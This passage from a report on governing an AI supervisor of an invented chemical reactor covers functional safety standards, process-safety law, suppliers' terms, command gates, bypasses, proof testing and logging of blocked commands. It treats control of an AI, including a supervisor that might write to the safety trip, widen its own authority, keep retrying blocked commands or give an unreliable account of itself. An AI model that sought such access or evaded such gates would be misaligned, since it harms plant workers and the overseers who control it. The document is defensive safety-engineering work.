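The AI supervisor belongs at level C because a bad setpoint makes the trip act more often. ISO/IEC give a similar example of an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A command gate would reduce this effect, but the supervisor could reach level D only if its separation and the controls on its behaviour removed the effect altogether, which is unlikely for a system designed to change the temperature.

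Advice is harder to classify. An operator might bypass the trip on the advice of an assistant that only displays text, yet a company might place that assistant at level D because it has no electronic connection to the trip. A company that uses this scheme should therefore consider how people will act on an assistant's output as well as what the assistant is connected to.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it has the properties a safety system needs. In Class I, they can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that meet the remaining requirements. In Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A simple model with a few well-understood inputs might belong in Class I, but a large LLM would be very difficult to place there.

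Class and usage level together indicate how much risk the AI brings. Drafting a maintenance summary and deciding when to trip a reactor may use the same LLM technology, but the second use is far more demanding.

TR 5469 also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, as in the invented reactor. Its control measures include a supervision function whose constraints keep a system "within safe limits", and mechanisms that detect when to switch away from the AI. These correspond closely to a command gate and the Simplex architecture. Engineers still have to supply the limits. Because TR 5469 sets no requirements, a company cannot claim to comply with it.

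A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to fill that gap. Experts on AI and on functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. It has three parts:

- Part 1 sets requirements, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, explains.
- Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.
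- Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

All three parts cover AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Part 1 could eventually give manufacturers and assessors an agreed way to judge an AI-based trip. But it is a general document, so it can't set a temperature limit for a particular reactor.

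### Process-safety and nuclear rules

The most demanding laws for a hazardous chemical plant may be ones that don't mention AI. In the United States, the Process Safety Management standard has applied since 1992 to employers that hold more than set quantities of listed dangerous chemicals. It is a regulation, although it is called a standard, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect plants and fine companies that break it.

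Employers must analyse the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years. They must also write operating procedures that include the process's limits, the consequences of exceeding them, and how to correct or avoid this. They must formally review changes to technology, equipment or procedures before making them. Letting an AI supervisor start changing setpoints would almost certainly count as such a change.

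The rule applies because of the chemicals on the site, whatever software controls them, so nobody has to settle the difficult question, raised by the AI Act, of whether an optimiser is a safety component. If the invented reactor held enough of a listed chemical, its owner would have to consider how the supervisor could cause an accident. In the EU, the Seveso III Directive similarly requires companies with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents.

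These laws require a company to determine its own limits and stay within them. This suits plants that differ greatly, but a poor hazard analysis produces poor rules. An inspector can see that a company has written down a maximum temperature, but may not know enough to tell whether it is the right one.

Nuclear regulators take a similar approach and check the result more closely. The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery designed for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety, and operators must satisfy a nuclear regulator instead. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules incorporate an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires a reactor's safety systems to be independent of its other systems. An AI system that ran a reactor's normal controls and could also disable its protection would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement.

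The 2024 joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators adds no binding rule on AI. In Britain, approval to use AI would depend on how well the operator showed that it had reduced the risk far enough, and the regulator could reject an AI system that no law explicitly forbids.

### Suppliers' terms

Suppliers of LLMs also restrict industrial uses by contract. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that customers can run on their own computers, prohibits uses that risk death or injury. It gives the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery as examples. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 had a narrower restriction. They prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and product safety components.

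OpenAI's wording could allow a plant to use an LLM to propose setpoints if an operator reviews each proposal, but Meta's wording contains no exception for human review. Both restrictions cover whole areas of use, so a customer cannot turn either into a check on individual commands. Suppliers also revise their terms, so a plant has to check the version that applies to its contract.

A supplier's usual remedies, suspending the customer's account or ending the licence, are also poorly suited to a plant. Neither blocks a dangerous command before it reaches a valve. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, a suspension could stop the AI supervisor in the middle of a batch, so the plant needs the same fallback as for a computer failure. If the model runs on the plant's own computer, it may keep working after the licence ends, until someone deletes it.

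These exclusions can also release a supplier from a duty under the EU's AI Act. If a German gas company turns a general-purpose LLM into a safety component for its network, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties under the Act. The original supplier must normally help by providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and access for testing. The amended Article 25 exempts a supplier that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

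One sentence in a supplier's terms can therefore leave the gas company responsible for a system it cannot fully examine. This gives suppliers a reason to exclude industrial safety uses even if their models might perform well. A company that wants to use a model this way should first negotiate a written agreement with the supplier. The Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models, even those under an open-source licence.

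### What the plant still has to work out

The invented reactor shows how far these instruments go. Some of its rules have a clear basis in a law or standard, but the details that a command gate needs nearly always come from the plant:

| Rule for the invented reactor | Closest outside requirement | What the plant must add |
|---|---|---|
| The AI supervisor may never write to the trip | IEC 61511's separation of control from protection | Every setting, password and network route that could affect the trip |
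| No setpoint above 88 °C | The US duty to document operating limits | The alarm temperature, the overshoot and the thermometer's error |
| No feed until the stirrer is turning | The general duty to analyse hazards | The rule itself, and a sensor that can show that the shaft is turning |
| Feed stops within 10 seconds of losing cooling | IEC 61511's requirements for safety functions, if the plant makes this one | The time limit, and equipment that can meet it |
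| The stirrer may not start while a technician is in the vessel | The Machinery Regulation's rules on starting | A reliable way to confirm that the vessel is empty |

Outside requirements are most specific about dangers that are similar across sites, such as moving machinery and disabled safety trips. The feed rule depends on the chemistry of one process, so legislators could not realistically have written it.

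Legislators could require companies to write down the actions their AI systems may never take, and to show which hazard each ban addresses and which equipment enforces it. The Machinery Regulation comes close to this with its defined task and movement space. Putting many more numbers into law would be a mistake, because a legal maximum of 88 °C would be too high for some reactions and needlessly low for others. The AI Act requires extensive documentation for high-risk systems, but it does not require such a list, and the supervisor in the invented reactor may not count as high-risk.

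## Who approves, tests and changes the rules?

A plant needs a written record of where each rule came from and a procedure for changing it. Without the record, an engineer at the invented reactor may find the number 88 in the command gate's rule file in five years and not know whether it protects the vessel or the quality of the product. The engineer could guess wrong and raise it.

### The rule record

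Process safety engineers already keep such records for trips. Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes a database at TOTAL's Port Arthur refinery in Texas that lists the harm each trip prevents, the other protection layers, the instruments involved, the safe state, the required tests and the precautions to take while the trip is out of service. Deshpande writes that at many sites the reasons for a trip appear only in hazard analysis reports.

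A record for a command gate can follow the same pattern. This one covers the invented reactor's feed rule:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Class | Feeding reagent into an unstirred vessel |
| Hazard | H-2: the vessel holds more unreacted reagent than the cooling could handle if it all reacted at once |
| Exact rule | Block "set feed rate" above zero unless the shaft sensor has shown at least 60 turns a minute within the last five seconds |
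| Assumptions | The sensor measures the shaft, not the motor. At 60 turns a minute, the reagent mixes well enough to react as it enters |
| Place of enforcement | Command gate. A separate interlock closes the feed valve if the stirrer stops during a charge |
| Fallback action | The feed goes to zero, the cooling continues and the operator gets an alarm |
| Owner | The site's process safety engineer, by name |
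| Test | Every year and after every relevant change: fill the vessel with water, isolate the feed line, stop the stirrer and send a feed command |
| Review date | 12 months after signing, or sooner if an assumption changes |

The assumptions are the most useful entry when something changes, because engineers can search them to find the rules that depend on a particular sensor or reaction.

HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* covers safeguards that reduce a risk by a factor of ten or less, which is too little to qualify for SIL 1. A command gate will often belong in this group, since engineers would struggle to justify claiming a larger reduction. HSE still expects a precise specification, competent staff, accurate documentation, periodic tests for hidden faults, backups and control over who can change the software.

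### Who signs the record

Several departments should sign off on a rule, because each can find mistakes the others would miss. Process safety engineers check that the rule prevents the hazard. Control engineers check that the gate receives the signals it needs. Operations staff check that they can run a batch under the rule and carry out the fallback. Cybersecurity staff check who can edit the rule file and whether a command could reach the valve without passing through the gate.

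OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* suggests that operations, maintenance and safety departments approve complex changes. Maintenance is worth including among the approvers here because its technicians will calibrate, replace and perhaps move the shaft sensor.

Koelemij wants clear ownership, with authority to settle conflicts between model performance, cybersecurity, control objectives and process safety. The owner of a rule that protects people should not be someone whose main job is to increase output.

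The AI supplier should not be able to relax a rule, because the rule protects against mistakes by the supplier's own product. The supplier also knows little about the plant's chemistry and has a commercial interest in a system that the gate rarely blocks. However, the supplier may learn of faults before its customers do. CISA says AI vendors should disclose any sign that their system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A contract can require such disclosure without giving the supplier access to the rule file.

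A 2008 accident shows why the production manager should not be able to relax a rule alone either. At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, an interlock was supposed to keep a reactive residue out of a vessel until operators had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it. According to CSB (2011), the operators bypassed the interlock, as they had done before "with managers' knowledge", and accidentally left out the solvent. The reaction ran away and the vessel exploded, killing two workers and injuring eight. CSB found that pressure to resume production had led the company to start the unit before completing its equipment checks. Operators also had not been fully trained on a new computer control system.

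The accident had several causes, and one more signature might not have prevented it. But a signatory from outside production would have had less reason to accept the bypass as normal. CSB also recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards (*Status Change Summary*, 2017). Engineers can do the same for each gate rule by considering who would want to switch it off, and when. For example, a shift might want to switch off the feed rule when it is behind schedule and a shaft sensor keeps failing.

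Operators can switch off the AI supervisor without a signature. Tightening a rule still needs review, because a tighter rule can block a protective command. The five-minute wait between feed-rate changes, for example, would have blocked one.

### Three changes to the invented reactor

Management of change is the formal review required before anyone alters equipment, software, limits or procedures. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the binding American rule, requires employers to consider the technical basis for a proposed change, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification.

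Suppose a chemist proposes a new catalyst for the invented reactor. A catalyst can't alter the heat of a given reaction, but it can favour side reactions that release more heat. Laboratory tests, which supply the technical basis, show that each kilogram of reagent now releases 625 kJ instead of 500 kJ. The cooling can still remove only 1,000 kJ a minute, so the highest safe feed rate falls from 2 kg a minute to

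$$\frac{1{,}000}{625} = 1.6 \text{ kg/min}.$$

The limit on unreacted reagent also changes. Warming the contents by 1 °C takes 500 kJ, so a batch at 80 °C can absorb 15,000 kJ before it reaches 110 °C, ignoring the cooling. With the old catalyst, 30 kg of reagent released that much heat, but now 24 kg does. If the hotter reaction also makes the temperature overshoot its setpoint by 7 °C instead of 5 °C, the highest safe setpoint falls from 88 °C to 86 °C. Engineers must also check that a trip at 110 °C still acts early enough to keep the contents below the vessel's design limit of 130 °C.

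The rest of the review follows from these results. The operating procedure must specify smaller charges, and the company might limit the change to a trial of three batches. The people who signed the original rules must sign the new ones. OSHA also requires employers to train the affected staff before start-up. The new limits must be set in the gate before the first batch with the new catalyst, because the old ones would let the supervisor feed too fast.

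Suppose maintenance staff move the thermometer that the temperature controller uses. This is a change, whereas fitting an identical thermometer in the same place would be a replacement in kind. In its new position, closer to the cooling surface, the thermometer can read 4 °C too low instead of 2 °C, so the highest safe setpoint falls to 95 − 5 − 4 = 86 °C. The rule that blocks setpoint increases when two thermometers differ by more than 3 °C also needs review, because the new position alone could trigger it.

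A new version of the AI model doesn't change the physics, so the numerical limits stay the same. Meeting the same specification does little to show that the new version is a replacement in kind, as a supplier might claim, because a learned model's specification does not determine what it will do in every plant state. OSHA's guidelines count computer program revisions as changes, and the Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* includes changes to software and control systems.

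When the model is replaced, engineers mainly need to check their assumptions about the supervisor. The new version may send commands that the old one never used, or give different advice about the trip. Engineers also need new evidence for the estimate of one harmful setpoint a year.

| Rule | New catalyst | Moved thermometer | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest setpoint | Re-derive | Re-derive | Keep |
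| Size and timing of setpoint increases | Re-derive | Re-derive if the thermometer responds more slowly | Keep |
| Highest feed rate and unreacted reagent | Re-derive | Keep | Keep |
| No feed until the stirrer is turning | Check that 60 turns a minute is still enough | Keep | Keep |
| Feed stops within 10 seconds of losing cooling | Re-derive the time limit | Keep | Keep |
| List of permitted commands | Keep, unless the recipe has new steps | Keep | Review |
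| No writes to the trip | Keep | Keep | Keep, but check for new routes to it |

"Keep" means engineers don't have to work out the rule again. They should still rerun its tests after any change to the gate or the supervisor.

A plant can review only the changes it knows about, so OSHA advises employers to set up ways to detect changes. A supplier that hosts the model could replace it without the plant knowing. The contract can require the supplier to keep the same version, and the gate can reject commands from any version the plant has not approved, although the gate's check works only if the supplier labels versions correctly.

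### Temporary bypasses

Technicians who switch off a safeguard to test or repair it may forget to switch it back on, or operators may get used to running without it. OSHA says that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and monitors a time limit.

At the Port Arthur refinery, an operator who suspects an instrument fault must confirm it by other signs before bypassing a trip, however unreliable the instrument has been. Nobody may use a bypass if the cause of a process upset is unknown. A form recording the reason, the affected equipment, the precautions and the signatures stays at the control panel while the bypass lasts. After 60 hours, or five shifts, a shift supervisor or superintendent must authorise any extension. When the extension runs out, the refinery must provide equivalent protection by other means. Deshpande adds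 that the refinery introduced an electronic form because paper copies in different places could show different statuses.

HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors of offshore oil and gas installations, also covers simultaneous bypasses. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they can remove too many layers of protection, so companies should assess the cumulative risk. HSE expects regular audits and a handover of active bypass details at every shift change. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from an American centre for chemical process safety, recommends a timer that automatically restores an interlock after a start-up.

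A command gate has an advantage over a trip here, because when a gate rule causes trouble, operators can usually keep the rule and switch off the AI supervisor. When a trip is out of service, the plant has to stop or run without it. For example, if the shaft sensor fails halfway through a batch, the gate blocks all feed from the supervisor. An operator who can see through a window that the liquid is turning can then feed the next charge by hand, without relaxing the rule for the supervisor. If the interlock on the feed valve uses the same sensor, it will need its own bypass, with a form and a time limit.

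If the plant does suspend a gate rule while the supervisor is running, the suspension should cover only one rule and one batch, and end automatically. Two people should sign for it, one of them from outside production. Before each charge, an operator could confirm that the stirrer is turning, in place of the failed sensor. The control-room screens should show that the rule is off, and the gate should keep logging the commands it would have blocked. The supervisor must not be able to request or extend the suspension.

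The ban on writing to the trip should have no bypass, because none of the supervisor's tasks requires writing to it. For other rules, frequent suspensions are a sign that the plant needs a better sensor or a different limit.

### Proof testing

A safeguard that rarely acts can fail without anyone noticing. If a fault in the gate's hardware lets every command through, the plant looks normal until a dangerous command arrives. Engineers run periodic proof tests to find such faults.

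Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults occur and $T$ the time between tests. The chance of a fault during one interval is about $\lambda T$. Because the fault can occur at any moment, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore approximately

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

For one fault in a million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives

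$$\frac{0.000001 \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0044.$$

Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.0004. The approximation holds only when $\lambda T$ is small, and it assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the faults, and these stay hidden for the rest of the gate's 20-year life, the average rises to about 0.013, almost three times as high as with a yearly test that finds them all.

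The quality of the test therefore matters as much as its frequency. HSE's offshore guide says tests should cover every element of a safety function, including duplicates. The records should show who did the test, the value at which the trip acted, how long the valves took to move and any faults. To test the feed rule, technicians should stop the real shaft, because they could miss a broken sensor if they only typed a speed of zero into the software.

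The formula does not cover a wrongly written rule. Suppose an engineer types 98 °C instead of 88 °C as the highest setpoint. The yearly test sends a setpoint of 120 °C, the gate blocks it and the technicians record a pass. But the gate will admit every setpoint between 88 °C and 98 °C, so for those commands its probability of failure on demand is 1. Weekly tests with the same setpoint would not reveal the error. Hardware faults occur at random times, whereas this error is present from the day the engineer loads the rule. A duplicate gate with the same file would have the same error.

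Tests at the boundary would find the typing error, since the gate should admit 88 °C and block 88.1 °C, but they would miss an error in the derivation. If the temperature overshoots by 8 °C instead of the assumed 5 °C, the limit should be 85 °C, but a gate that enforces 88 °C would still pass these tests. Engineers can find this kind of error by measuring the overshoot in safe trials, or by asking someone who did not write the rule to derive it again from the hazard. They can also replay commands from good batches to find rules that block too much.

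Engineers can also check the tests by deliberately introducing an error into a copy of the rules, a method called mutation testing. For example, they might delete the requirement for a stirrer reading from the last five seconds. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss that error if someone made it by accident.

For these reasons, engineers should not enter 0.0044 for the gate in a layer of protection analysis. That figure would mean that the gate misses only about one dangerous command in 228. The hardware may be that reliable, but nobody has shown that the rules are.

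### Blocked commands as near misses

OSHA describes a near miss as an event that could have had a serious consequence but did not. Its binding rule requires employers to start investigating an incident within 48 hours if it could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. Most blocked commands are much less serious. In Rosenthal's trial, for example, most blocks came from a misplaced limit.

A plant therefore has to sort these blocks. It should investigate every attempt to write to the trip or widen the supervisor's authority, even if other safeguards would have prevented harm, because the attempt may reveal a route or motive that engineers had not considered. It should also investigate any command that could have led to a hazard if the gate had failed. The owner of each rule can review the remaining blocks in weekly batches.

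Reviewers need to work out what data the supervisor had, what would have happened if the gate had let the command through, and which safeguard would have acted next. They should use the gate's log and the plant's measurements, not the supervisor's account.

The gate should group repeated attempts at a blocked command into one alarm. HSE cites industry guidance that an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable, while more than one a minute is likely to be unacceptable. If every block raised an alarm, a supervisor that retried a blocked command every 40 seconds would exceed the higher figure by itself.

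Managers will probably want to track the number of blocks each month, but this number is easy to misread:

| Change in the count | Reassuring explanations | Worrying explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The plant ran more batches, or engineers tightened a limit | The model has become less accurate, a sensor is drifting or an attacker is testing the gate |
| Falls | The supervisor proposes better commands | Someone relaxed a limit, the log has stopped working or commands are bypassing the gate |

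Blocked commands are easier to compare as a share of all commands, because the count also depends on how many commands were issued. If the gate blocks 12 of 600 commands in March and 20 of 2,000 in April, the count rises but the rate halves, from 2% to 1%. Comparisons also need to cover the same rules and model version.

Chance can also explain some changes in the monthly count. If blocks occur independently and average four a month, about one month in 20 will have eight or more. Real blocks often come in clusters, because one misunderstanding can produce several attempts, so the count will vary even more. A single bad month is a reason to read the log, but it is weak evidence that the supervisor has become worse.

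A rule that has never blocked anything is the hardest to judge, because the supervisor may never have sent the forbidden command or the rule may not work. Someone may propose deleting it as unnecessary, which is one of the ways Carlucci and colleagues expect protection to erode. Engineers can test the rule by isolating the equipment and sending the gate a forbidden command. If the gate blocks it, the rule should stay for as long as the hazard does, because a rule such as the ban on disabling the trip may be needed only once in the life of the plant.
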